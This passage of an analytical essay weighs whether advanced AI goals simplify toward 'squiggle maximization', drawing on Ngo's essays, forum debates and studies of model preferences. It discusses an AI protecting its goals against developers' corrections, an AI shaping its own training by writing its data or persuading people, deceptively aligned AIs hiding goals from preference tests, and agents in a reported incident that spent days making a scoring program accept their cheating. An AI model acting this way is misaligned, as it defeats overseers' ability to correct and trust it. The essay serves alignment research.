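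The model also leaves out how an AI might change its own goals. A follow-up from May 2026, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that reflection and deliberation might be the dominant cause of AI motivations, and predicts that these motivations will keep changing after deployment as AIs gain better memory and more control over their own learning. An AI that thought about its goals might choose to simplify them even without weight decay, or it might consider a simpler goal and decide to keep the one it has.

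## Simpler values against keeping existing values

Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023), published a year before his essay on squiggles, describes how an agent might simplify its own values. The title refers to a process in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler values with broader scope. Ngo models this process on scientific progress. General relativity let physicists treat Newton's laws as a special case, and evolutionary theory let biologists treat most animal behaviour as examples of traits that help animals leave descendants.

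Scientists can't simplify a theory so far that it gets the planets' orbits wrong. An agent revising its values has no such observations to match, so it can only compare a simpler value with what it already cares about. Ngo calls the pull toward keeping existing values and goals conservatism. A woman who loves her dog might come to care about all animals, which would simplify her values without her giving up much. Caring only about the total weight of animals would be simpler still, but she would have to give up nearly everything she loved about the dog.

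Ngo used to think that the main drawback of simple values was slowness, because working out what they recommend from first principles takes a long time. He changed his mind because an agent can do that work once and reuse the result. For example, a utilitarian doesn't recalculate the value of keeping promises every time she makes one. Unsystematic values can also be slow to apply, as when religious scholars argue for centuries about how each rule in a holy book applies to modern life.

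People seem to systematize their values mainly in morality. Few of us feel a need to find the principle behind our taste in food. Ngo therefore warns against relying too heavily on moral examples, and he thinks AIs may systematize their values much less than humans do.

### What an AI's early values might become

Ngo expects an advanced AI to start out with a mixture of values closely tied to whatever earned it reward. People would approve of some of these, such as honesty, and would approve of others, such as curiosity, only in some contexts. They would dislike the rest but reward them by mistake, as when an AI learns to value appearing trustworthy. At first the AI would behave acceptably, because a sudden betrayal would conflict with many of its values at once. What worries Ngo is how the AI might later combine them:

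| Early values | What they might become |
|---|---|
| emotional connections with humans, appearing trustworthy | gaining influence over humans |
| curiosity, access to more tools, stockpiling resources | gaining power over the world |
| human morality, coordinating with other AIs | benevolence towards other agents |
| obedience, human morality | doing what the human would have wanted in some idealized setting |

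Ngo counts the last two outcomes as helpful. The same early value can lead to different results, depending on what the AI combines it with. In another of his examples, the AI combines obedience with appearing trustworthy instead of with human morality, and ends up wanting high reward.

Ngo also lists squiggles as something an AI might come to want after first wanting high reward, though he is cautious about this example. He argues that wanting reward is unlikely to last, because it is unclear what getting reward would mean after training ends, and because systematization favours values that apply in a wider range of situations. That gives an AI a reason to start caring about the outside world, but it doesn't explain why the AI would choose squiggles.

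Several things could lead an AI to keep its existing values. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, so the network's values would normally change slowly. It may also change the early layers less easily than the later ones, which would protect any values stored there. Developers might also build in a tendency to keep existing values, since a model whose core parts often shift is unreliable. Other pressures favour simpler values. For example, if developers reward an AI for accurately describing its intentions before each task, it may learn to prefer intentions that it can describe and justify quickly.

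On balance, Ngo expects the first human-level AIs to be more conservative than people. Human brains have little room and learn from little data, so they need to simplify, while artificial networks are much less constrained. An AI that started with values related to its training tasks would find squiggle maximization alien and undesirable. Even if it were only about as conservative as a person, it would hesitate to change its values so radically.

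### Values that become narrower

Simplification can also make a value narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. Suppose an AI learns to value acquiring resources, and its developers then fine-tune it in settings where money is the only resource. There, wanting money earns as much reward as wanting resources in general. If wanting money is simpler, the AI may lose the broader value. Similarly, a person may set out to do good in general and end up caring mainly about one cause, or start by valuing friendship and end up valuing three particular friends.

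Concretization can complete the simplification that systematization begins. Suppose an AI has ten values that each take up the same amount of space, and it merges nine of them into one value of that size. Dropping the tenth would now save half the total space, compared with a tenth before the merge, even though the AI might once have considered it as important as the others.

This fits poorly with the squiggle maximizer hypothesis, which assumes that the simplest goals are broadly scoped. In the money example, the pressure towards simplicity favours the narrower value. Concretization is also how Ngo suggested training might prune away a deceptive AI's hidden goal.

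### The utilitarian analogy

Ngo's clearest example of value systematization is utilitarianism, which holds that we should bring about as much welfare as possible. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, but come to see honesty, fairness and loyalty as ways of increasing welfare. Ngo's 2024 essay uses three theories of welfare to show how far this can go, with each one giving up more of our existing values than the one before:

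- Objective-list theories count several things as good for a person, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, whether or not she wants them.
- Preference theories count only whether she gets what she wants. One rule replaces the list, but a hermit who wants neither friends nor knowledge loses nothing by going without them.
- Hedonic theories count only pleasure and suffering. A man whose wife secretly despises him is then as well off as a man whose wife loves him, as long as both feel equally happy. A preference theory can distinguish the two, since most people want their partners really to love them.

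If only pleasure matters, ordinary human lives are probably an inefficient way to produce it. A consistent hedonic utilitarian might want to turn as much matter as possible into hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce the most happiness. As with a squiggle goal, the total value is the sum of the value in each small piece of matter, and the goal has no obvious limit in space or time. Somebody who values friendship and knowledge might see almost as little value in a universe full of hedonium as in one full of squiggles.

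A toy calculation shows how conservatism decides where such a process stops. Suppose an agent has made 100 judgements about which of two outcomes is better, and is considering four sets of values. (The numbers are invented.)

| Values | Length in bits | Earlier judgements reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Objective list | 500 | 0 |
| Preferences | 60 | 8 |
| Pleasure | 20 | 20 |
| Squiggles | 10 | 50 |

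Squiggles reverse half of the judgements because the number of squiggles in an outcome is unrelated to what the agent used to care about, so it matches the earlier judgements only by chance. Suppose the agent adds *p* bits to a goal's length for each judgement the goal reverses, then chooses the goal with the lowest total. If *p* is above 55, the agent keeps its list. If *p* is between about 3.3 and 55, it chooses preferences, and if *p* is between about 0.33 and 3.3, it chooses pleasure. It chooses squiggles only if *p* is below about 0.33, which means it hardly cares about its earlier judgements.

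Even then, squiggles come out best only because the table leaves out indifference. An agent that values nothing and decides by tossing a coin also reverses half of its earlier judgements on average, and "return 0" is shorter than any squiggle goal. So squiggles are never the best choice in this model, whatever the value of *p*. A goal of pleasure avoids this problem because it still matches most of what the agent valued before. Hedonic utilitarians have kept something that nearly everyone cares about, so they are a poor model for an agent that keeps none of its earlier values.

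### How far do utilitarians go?

Several readers doubted that the analogy describes real people. One wrote that the vast majority of philosophers don't favour maximizing hedonium, and that pure hedonistic utilitarianism is relatively rare. Another questioned whether philosophers who profess it live by it, since they may still listen to complex music, raise families and seek status through their arguments. Ngo agreed that most professed hedonic utilitarians are not fully committed, but found it striking that they care about making hedonium at all.

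That gives some support to his claim that a mind can come to want something very simple. But these people added the simple value to their older ones without replacing them. Someone who gives a tenth of her income to reduce suffering may still spend her evenings playing the cello. An AI that gained a simple value in this way might make some squiggles, but it would also do many other things.

People often report that their values grow richer with age, as sunwillrise did in the debate over whether goals shrink along with beliefs. A commenter on the 2023 essay compared moral judgement to skill at chess, where beginners learn what each piece is worth and experts learn exceptions to those rules, then exceptions to the exceptions. Another reader replied that chess has one simple final value, winning. Both descriptions fit chess, because a player can have a simple goal and a very complicated sense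 of how to reach it. Utilitarians and their critics disagree about whether human values have a similar single goal behind them.

Ngo also wrote that sympathy for hedonic utilitarianism is strongly correlated with intelligence, and called this a "somewhat worrying datapoint" in favour of squiggle maximizers. He cited no study, and the readers who replied didn't supply one, so the claim should count as his impression. Supporting it would take a survey that tested people's intelligence and asked which theory of welfare they accept. A finding that people with high scores are more willing to sacrifice one life to save five wouldn't be enough, because someone who accepts an objective-list or preference theory might do the same.

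If such a correlation exists, education and culture might explain it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whom a commenter quoted, told twelve groups of people stories about disgusting but harmless acts. Students at the University of Pennsylvania were the only group in which a majority (73%) tolerated the act in a story about a man and a dead chicken, although they were just as likely as the others to say that seeing it would bother them. When Haidt asked working-class adults a few blocks away why the acts were wrong, many stared at him in disbelief. The students had learned to judge only by whether an act caused harm and to override their other reactions. Haidt did not present this as a difference in intelligence.

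Another commenter suggested more reasons why humans simplify their morals. We can't reason explicitly about a value until we put it into words, and we can't handle many words at once. Philosophers gain status by producing simple theories that fit many intuitions, and simple values are easier to display to neighbours. People may also carry over a taste for simplicity from science, where it works well, to morality, where it may not. The commenter wasn't sure how any of this applied to AI. Most of these reasons depend on human limits or human social life, so they give little support to a prediction about superintelligence.

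### Values as convenient summaries

Suppose an agent values X, Y and Z, and discovers a simpler value W that accounts for all three. A commenter called Thane asked why the agent would start to care about W. It wants X, Y and Z, and discovering a shorter way to describe them gives it no reason to want anything else. It might use W as a quick guide when planning, but it would keep checking that W led to X, Y and Z.

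Thane's explanation starts from the many levels at which we can describe the world, from atoms to people to economies. To plan at a higher level, an agent has to translate its values into that level's terms. If *u* scores the detailed outcomes *l*, the translated value of a higher-level state *h* is u′(h) = E[u(l) | h], the average value of the detailed outcomes consistent with that state.

For example, suppose a woman cares only about whether her grandmother is happy, and assigns that happiness a value of 1. If her grandmother has an 80% chance of being happy in a strong economy and a 60% chance in a weak one, the strong economy is worth 0.8 to her and the weak one 0.6, so she has a reason to support economic growth. But if a policy would help the economy and close her grandmother's care home, she should oppose it, because she valued growth only for making her grandmother more likely to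 be happy.

Higher levels have fewer things to keep track of, so different values can merge on the way up. Someone who cares about Alice and Bob might summarize this as caring about people, and at the highest level only one value, such as human flourishing, might remain. The result looks like value systematization, but the original values are still the terminal goals. Thane thought people who spend most of their time on large-scale questions can forget this and start to value the summary for its own sake, a mistake an ideal agent wouldn't make.

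Ngo replied that finding a new abstraction often changes the concepts beneath it. Before Darwin, people noticed that organisms seemed well-fitted to their surroundings, but this idea was mixed up with their theology. Darwin's theory went beyond summarizing the idea by showing that it was too vague, and people replaced it. Values can be vague in the same way. Someone who believes in both honesty and kindness may have no way to decide what to do when they conflict. She can keep both values and accept that they leave many cases unsettled, or she can find a principle that settles those cases and accept that it may slightly change what she means by honesty.

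Thane answered that people with conflicting rules do choose, even if they hesitate, so in practice they must give the rules some relative weight. Ngo thought this only replaced the problem with another one, how to set the weights, because nothing in the rules themselves determines them. Another commenter pointed out that an agent could add a special case, such as "in this situation, kindness wins", or follow whichever value felt stronger at the time. Either method resolves the conflict without simplifying the values.

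They then discussed a single gear in a large machine. Thane said that someone who wanted the gear to turn once a minute would still want that after learning what the whole machine was for. Ngo suggested that the person might come to care about whichever gear drives the piston. If the gear repaired itself by constantly replacing its atoms, it would be unclear when it stopped being the same gear, and "the gear that moves the piston" might be a much simpler thing to value. Thane thought that in such cases the person would be learning what she had valued all along, like someone who corrects a wrong account number before sending money to a friend.

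By the end, Ngo was claiming that agents systematize their values to the extent that they prefer simplicity, or to the extent that their world models are incomplete and they want clear preferences in a wide range of situations. Thane accepted that a preference for simplicity could have this effect, but noted that it would have to be strong enough to override the values it simplified, and that larger changes to those values would require a stronger preference. Neither had evidence about how strong this preference would be in an AI.

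Squiggles fit badly with either account. Someone who summarizes her concern for Alice and Bob does so with broader concepts such as people, societies and flourishing, not with molecules. A pattern of nickel atoms wouldn't summarize anything in Ngo's table of early values, and it wouldn't settle a conflict between honesty and kindness in a way that anyone who cared about either would accept.

### Agents that protect their goals

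The objection Ngo finds most compelling is that AIs themselves would try to stop their goals from changing. Suppose an AI wants forests and can plant 100 square kilometres of them a year. Rewriting itself with simpler goals would make it twice as capable, but the new version would spend only 30% of its effort on forests, so it would plant 60 square kilometres a year. Given its present goals, the AI should refuse the change, even though refusing leaves it less capable. It should accept only if the new version would spend more than half of its effort on forests.

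Ngo develops the objection in *Coalitional agency*, the last essay in his 2024 sequence. He credits Bostrom with the idea that protecting one's goals is a useful strategy for a wide range of agents. An agent may sometimes benefit from changing its goals, but afterward it won't want to change them back, so the loss, judged by its present goals, could be permanent.

But no agent can keep its goals completely fixed while it learns. Ngo imagines a medieval believer who wants above all to get his soul into heaven, but then concludes that souls and heaven don't exist. He would do better to drop the goal or adapt it, for example by trying to avoid torture while he is alive. Ngo therefore expects agents to both conserve and systematize their goals to some degree.

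### A coalition of goals

Ngo describes the balance between simplifying values and keeping existing ones by treating an agent as a coalition of subagents, parts that each pursue their own goal. One subagent might want forests, another music, and a third to make the agent's goals more systematic. The agent's goals change as the subagents bargain. A goal can secure a lasting share of influence early on, much as Ngo says his childhood goals still affect what he does. Later goals may belong to far more sophisticated subagents, but those subagents have to respect the earlier agreement.

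A coalition protects against gradual drift because the original goals keep their share at every step. If an AI instead compared each new set of values only with the previous set, many small changes could take it far from where it began. The coalition's final goals therefore depend heavily on the AI's starting goals, whereas squiggle maximizers would all end up with similar goals (or goals that seem similar to us). Ngo suggests that squiggle-maximization might be a limiting case, in which the wish for systematic goals has so much bargaining power that the AI's other goals get nothing.

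Ngo mainly uses "conservatism" to mean an obligation to respect the interests of agents that already exist. Scott Garrabrant persuaded him that he had also been using it for a different idea, the assumption that large agents grow by merging smaller ones.

Ngo admits that the picture rests on doubtful assumptions. It treats goals as if they knew their own situation and could act to preserve themselves, although researchers still debate whether even whole AIs have that kind of awareness. He finds such awareness plausible for large subagents, like those corresponding to a broad worldview, and less plausible for smaller ones.

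The AI must also have some control over how its goals develop. Gradient descent changes a network without its consent, but Ngo thinks that in the long run an AI could influence this process by choosing or writing its own training data, by controlling what it explores or thinks about during training, or by persuading people to train it differently.

The subagents must also keep their agreements. A later version of the AI may find that a promise made by an earlier, less intelligent version is foolish and would take a lot of resources to keep. Ngo answers that an agent that breaks its past promises can't expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now, so it has a reason to build trust in itself. Keeping old promises also gets easier as the agent gains resources. For example, an adult can build in a weekend the treehouse they might have had no way to get as a child.

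### Dividing ten cakes

In a 2025 essay, Ngo argued that the standard way of combining goals treats the members of a coalition badly. Suppose Alice and Bob each value every extra cake equally, and they must form a single agent that divides ten cakes. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that, under assumptions many people find reasonable, the new agent's utility function must be a weighted average of theirs, such as U = 0.6a + 0.4b, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of cakes Alice and Bob get.

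Giving all ten cakes to Alice then scores 6, and an even split scores only 5, so Bob gets nothing. If the weights are equal, every division scores 5, and the slightest incentive could move all the cakes from one person to the other. Likewise, an AI that adds up its points for clocks and squiggles turns all its nickel into whichever yields more points.

Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the cakes, but the loser would be tempted to break the deal. The new agent would also violate the independence condition of von Neumann and Morgenstern, because an expected-utility maximizer never prefers a coin toss between two options to both of the options themselves. Garrabrant argues that rational agents needn't satisfy this condition, since they should be able to commit to values such as fairness. One way to build in fairness is to maximize the product *ab* instead of a weighted sum. An even split then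 scores 25, a nine-to-one split scores 9, and giving everything to one person scores zero. A coalition that combined its goals like this would never give everything to one goal.

Ngo is more interested in procedures that the members can trust without knowing each other's true preferences. When two children share a cake, one can cut and the other choose, so neither gains by lying. For an AI's subagents, he suggests prediction markets to combine their beliefs, auctions to decide whose plan the AI carries out, and votes to settle disagreements about values. In one kind of vote, each option's chance of winning equals its share of the ballots. A goal with 5% of the votes would win one time in twenty, which gives subagents that back more popular goals a reason to offer its supporters a compromise.

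Ngo calls his account speculative and vague, and hopes to make it formal enough to yield predictions. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) sets out a more formal model of an agent with subagents. Each subagent is a probability distribution over outcomes, and the whole agent pools them. The simplest kind of pooling is averaging, so if one subagent assigns an outcome a probability of 0.8 and another assigns it 0.4, the whole agent assigns it 0.6. The model describes how an agent pools its subagents at a single moment, so it doesn't test whether one of them would take over as the agent became more intelligent.

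### Would a coalition last?

One reader of the 2025 essay thought Ngo had misunderstood people who value every cake equally. If Alice and Bob don't know in advance which of them will be easier to supply with cake, the reader argued, they could agree to give everything to that person. Each would have an even chance of getting slightly more than twice as many cakes as under an equal split, so both should accept. Ngo replied that each would then have a reason to lie during the bargaining about how hard they are to supply, and that whoever learned they would get no more cake would have a reason to defect.

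Another reader argued that two merging AIs would want a deal where neither could do better without the other doing worse, and that a merger achieves this if and only if it produces an expected-utility maximizer. This argument seriously challenges Ngo's theory of agency, but it gives less support to the squiggle maximizer hypothesis, because an expected-utility maximizer can have a utility function with a separate term for each of the original agents' goals. If those goals have diminishing returns, it will usually satisfy all of them to some extent.

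Another objection was that subagents could pick a leader at random and let it take over. Ngo answered that this would waste a great deal. Suppose two goals share ten units of material, and each goal's value is the square root of the amount it receives. An even split gives each goal a value of √5, about 2.24. If a coin toss gives everything to one of them, each has an expected value of ½ × √10, about 1.58. However, if each goal's value equals the amount it receives, both methods give an expected value of 5. Subagents whose goals have fixed returns, such as one point per squiggle, therefore have less reason to prefer sharing, unless the AI can serve several of those goals at once.

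Ngo compared such takeovers to countries becoming dictatorships. He said this does happen, but those countries tend to lose ground to the ones that don't. A reader objected that democracy has been common only since the eighteenth century, and that its advantage may disappear when AI can do most human work. A government that needs its citizens' labour has to give them something in return, and AI could remove that need. Similarly, a powerful subagent may have little reason to bargain with weaker ones once it no longer needs their help.

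Ngo's 2026 slides describe a choice between centralized agents, which are more efficient, and distributed agents, whose parts have more autonomy and which are more robust to unexpected events. He hopes that a coalition could have both advantages, but grants that robustness is hard to define formally. One commenter expected a group of AIs with identical values to coordinate better than any such coalition, since they would have no reason to deceive one another. Ngo replied that AIs with the same values might still not trust each other, because each might be unsure that the others really shared its values. Another commenter thought that a world of many independent AIs would last only until one of them could stop the rest.

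Ngo accepts that his coalitions and ideal, single-minded planners would behave alike in the limit of perfect intelligence. He places that limit well beyond superintelligence, at the point where an AI could plan in the real world as precisely as the chess program Stockfish plans in chess. He thinks that before that point, an agent with a clever plan still benefits from having a part that can object that such plans usually fail, even if that part can't find the mistake.

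### Complex goals can still be misaligned

Even if AIs protect their early values, those values may be bad. An AI that learned to value appearing trustworthy and stockpiling resources could keep both values forever without simplifying either. It would never want squiggles, but people might still lose control of the future to it. It would also have a reason to resist developers who tried to correct its goals, because a correction would change the values it wants to keep. Keeping existing values therefore helps people only if those values are already good when the AI becomes able to defend them.

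A coalition might improve the odds slightly. Ngo suggests that a subagent aligned with humans could gain influence because it could warn people about the others, even if it never did. He also hopes that an AI that stays loyal to its own past selves will treat humans similarly, though he warns against wishful thinking. One commenter expected coalitions to beat single-minded maximizers and pointed to the Persian and Roman empires, which often respected the religions and customs of peoples who surrendered. But the commenter saw no guarantee that a coalition of superintelligent agents would respect human values any more than people respect the values of ants.

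## What measurements of current models show

If the squiggle maximizer hypothesis is right, more capable models should have preferences that are more consistent, follow from fewer principles and apply more broadly. Researchers have mostly studied consistency, because they can test it by asking a model to make many choices and checking whether the choices contradict each other.

Preferences can become perfectly consistent and still be far from simple. Suppose someone chooses between every pair of 500 outcomes. That makes 124,750 choices, which would take 124,750 bits to record if they followed no pattern. If the choices never contradict each other, they form a ranking, and recording an arbitrary ranking takes log₂(500!), or about 3,767 bits. But a ranking based only on the number of lives saved can be described by one short rule. Consistent preferences can also be narrow, like those of a collector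 who cares only about the stamps in one album.

### Fitting utilities to choices

Much of this work builds on *Utility Engineering* by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty. The model had to pick the preferred outcome by answering only "A" or "B". The team usually asked each question ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders.

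Models don't always give the same answer, so the team gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ² instead of a single fixed number. The fitted probability that a model chooses x over y is

P = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a random draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If the averages are 2 and 0, it should do so about 98% of the time. The team then checked how well the fitted utilities predicted choices that it had left out of the fitting.

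The predictions were more accurate for larger models. These models also had fewer preference cycles, where a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models had cycles in less than 1%.

This is good evidence that the models' stated preferences became more consistent. However, the method fits two numbers to each outcome, or 1,000 in all, so a model with hundreds of unrelated likes and dislikes could fit as well as one with a single principle.

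### Do the utilities add up?

Mazeika and colleagues also offered models gambles, such as even odds of $100 or nothing. They compared each gamble's fitted utility with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. The gap was smaller in larger models, even when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the weighted average of the utilities of the individual candidates winning. Larger models therefore behave more as if they weigh the value of each possible outcome by its probability, but an agent with almost any goal could do that.

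The results for quantities look less like squiggle-maximization. When the team varied the amount of something, such as the number of lives saved in a country, the utilities often closely fitted

U = a ln N + b,

where N is the amount. Each doubling then adds the same utility, so going from one unit to two is worth as much as going from a million to two million. A squiggle maximizer that scored one point per squiggle would value the second step a million times as much as the first. Some of the flattening may come from the method, which infers utilities from how reliably a model picks one outcome over another. The formula is short, but each kind of good needs its own *a* and *b*, and the team dropped goods that fitted it badly.

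The closest thing to evidence of fewer principles comes from 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations and two endings. Suppose a good ending is worth 10 and a bad one 0. A start that leads to the good ending 70% of the time should then be worth 7, and one that leads to it 20% of the time should be worth 2. The values of the two endings therefore account for the utilities of all four situations. Larger models fit this pattern more closely, but it largely disappeared when the team used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

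These models seem to value some things as means to others, so fewer terminal values can explain their choices within a scenario. But the researchers chose the scenarios' endings, and the result doesn't show whether models come to have fewer terminal values overall.

### Breadth and resistance to change

There is less evidence about whether preferences become broader. The fine-tuning experiments with bad medical advice tested only breadth across subjects, but Mazeika and colleagues tested breadth across time by asking models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums delayed by up to 60 months.

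In larger models, a hyperbolic curve fitted the choices better and an exponential curve fitted them worse. Hyperbolic discounting gives the distant future more weight than exponential discounting does. If money a month away is worth 91% as much as money now, money five years away is worth about 14% as much with hyperbolic discounting, but only 0.3% with exponential discounting. People also discount hyperbolically, so the models may have learned this from human writing. A preference about money over five years is also much narrower than a goal that covers our lightcone.

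An AI with a broad goal would also have more use for power. The models moderately favoured outcomes that gave an AI power without coercion, but this preference didn't grow with capability. More capable models tended to disfavour outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, with some exceptions.

The utilities of larger models also became more alike, which resembles the convergence the hypothesis predicts. The researchers suspect the cause is overlapping training data. They also wrote the list of outcomes, so a model could reveal a desire for squiggles only if squiggles were on the list.

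The team also added outcomes in which one of the model's preferences reversed in the future. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strong preferences. If their actions followed these choices, greater capability would make them less willing to let their values change. But choosing "A" or "B" is very different from resisting retraining, and the team says its results don't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

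### Wording, order and context

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities they measured in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed little when they translated the questions, added typos, relabelled the options or placed the questions after long software logs. This matters because utilities that changed with the wording of a question would be poor evidence of stable values.

The order of the options sometimes mattered more. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. It always picked the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. The team concluded that the model picks "A" when it is indifferent, so they counted its answers to the $3,000 question as a 50–50 preference. Averaging over both orders made the utilities fit much better across many models. This explanation is convincing for the car, but the averaging also removes one kind of inconsistency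 before the team measures how consistent the model is.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices five models made when asked directly with those they made while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of categories stayed the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. If a model treated ten lives in one region as equal to one life elsewhere, a change of that size would raise the ten to about 25 or lower it to about four.

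Trhlik and colleagues also had the models compare 15 countries on six traits, such as having a more interesting culture or a higher life expectancy. For each trait, they checked every pair of contexts for a significant difference. They found significant differences in 15 of 60 cases for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, and in 33 of 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most sensitive.

This is some evidence against the claim that greater capability makes preferences more consistent, though five models are too few to establish a trend. Capable writers also adapt to their readers, so Claude may have been choosing what suited a Reddit post instead of changing its own preferences. But then its answers to the bare question may also reflect what it thinks suits that context.

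*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem when models estimate what a person wants. If a model estimates that a customer would pay $30 for a lamp and $50 for a chair, it should also estimate that she would pay $20 to exchange the lamp for the chair. But no single utility function could faithfully reproduce the models' answers. This is only indirect evidence about the models' own preferences, because the questions were about someone else's.

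### Do the preferences guide behaviour?

A model that ranks outcomes may still do nothing to bring them about. In addition to forced choices, Mazeika and colleagues gave models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, but these questions tested only what the models said they would choose.

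*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. Zhou and Ackerman first repeated the utility fitting with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then told each model that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if it won. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations. Other models judged pairs of entries without knowing what the sponsor had offered.

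| Difference between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first entry, ignoring ties |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A plea to try hard, against no plea | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class", against calling it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The models did better work when the prompt urged them to and worse work when the outcome was harmful, so the lack of an effect doesn't mean that the judges couldn't detect differences or that the models ignored the sponsor. As Zhou and Ackerman conclude, a coherent ranking shouldn't count as evidence that its contents motivate the model. A ranking could still affect other behaviour, such as which plan an agent chooses.

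Choices with consequences may reveal more about a model's preferences than its own statements do. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred models' preferences from decisions with uncertain outcomes, and found that the inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

None of these studies measures how complicated a model's goals are. A study could do this by finding the shortest list of principles that reproduces each model's choices, then checking whether more capable models need shorter lists. As with any measure of description length, the result would depend on which concepts the principles could use.

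### Systematic and random errors

An AI that steadily pursued the wrong goal should keep making the same kind of mistake, while one that had no stable goal might fail differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models the same task at least 30 times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the systematic part, and variance is the random part. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

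In programming tasks, the team recorded which tests a model's code passed. If a model passes a test in a proportion *p* of its attempts, its error on that test is 1 − p, of which (1 − p)² is systematic and p(1 − p) is random. Incoherence is the random part divided by the total error, which equals *p*. A model that always fails the test has an incoherence of 0, and one that passes half the time has an incoherence of 0.5.

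Incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Harder questions usually take longer, so the team also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent but about as accurate.

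Model size had a less uniform effect. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In an artificial task, the team trained networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that the networks improved faster at learning the right objective than at pursuing it reliably over many steps.

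Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a forum post from February 2026, objects that their technical meaning of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one. On their programming measure, for example, a model that goes from passing a test 50% of the time to passing it 90% of the time rises in incoherence from 0.5 to 0.9, although most people would say it has become more reliable.

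But this can't explain the difference between long and short attempts, because their accuracy was similar. Suppose one model always passes the first of two tests and always fails the second, while another model passes each test half the time. Both pass half of the tests overall, but the first model has an incoherence of 0, and the second, which is less predictable, has an incoherence of 0.5.

*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts that errors become more incoherent with longer reasoning, but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes, some of which may be easy to fix. Averaging several answers divides the variance by the number of answers. If an error consists of 0.1 from bias and 0.3 from variance, averaging four answers reduces the variance to 0.075, and its share of the error falls from 75% to about 43%. An agent acting in the world usually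 can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the first one and try again.

The split also doesn't measure how simple a model's goal is. A model can pursue a very simple goal inconsistently, and a model that always confuses two chemicals makes a systematic error that doesn't come from any goal. The study gives some reason to doubt that current models pursue single goals steadily, but it doesn't show what they would pursue if they became steadier.

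A survey reported by Hägele and colleagues addressed single goals more directly. Five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by how well a single fixed utility function could explain their behaviour. Entities that ranked higher in the first ranking tended to rank lower in the second. This goes against the hypothesis, but it measures the impressions of only 11 people, who may have found the behaviour of more intelligent entities harder to explain.

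### Unwanted aims so far

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents' main motive was to understand how the test's scoring program worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents spent days trying to make that program accept their cheating.

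The agents' aim was closely connected to the task and nothing like wanting squiggles. Ngo expects an AI's early values to be close to whatever earned it reward, and thinks simplification might come later. Someone who expects AI goals to stay complicated would also expect current agents to care about test scores. If both views gave such an incident a 90% chance, it would provide no reason to favour either.

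These observations also can't rule out a hidden goal. A deceptively aligned AI that wanted squiggles would have a reason to give acceptable answers to questions about its preferences and to work normally whatever a sponsor offered. There is no evidence that the models in these studies did this, but the studies would have had difficulty detecting it.

METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such records, kept over several generations of models, could show whether unwanted aims were becoming simpler and less dependent on particular tasks.
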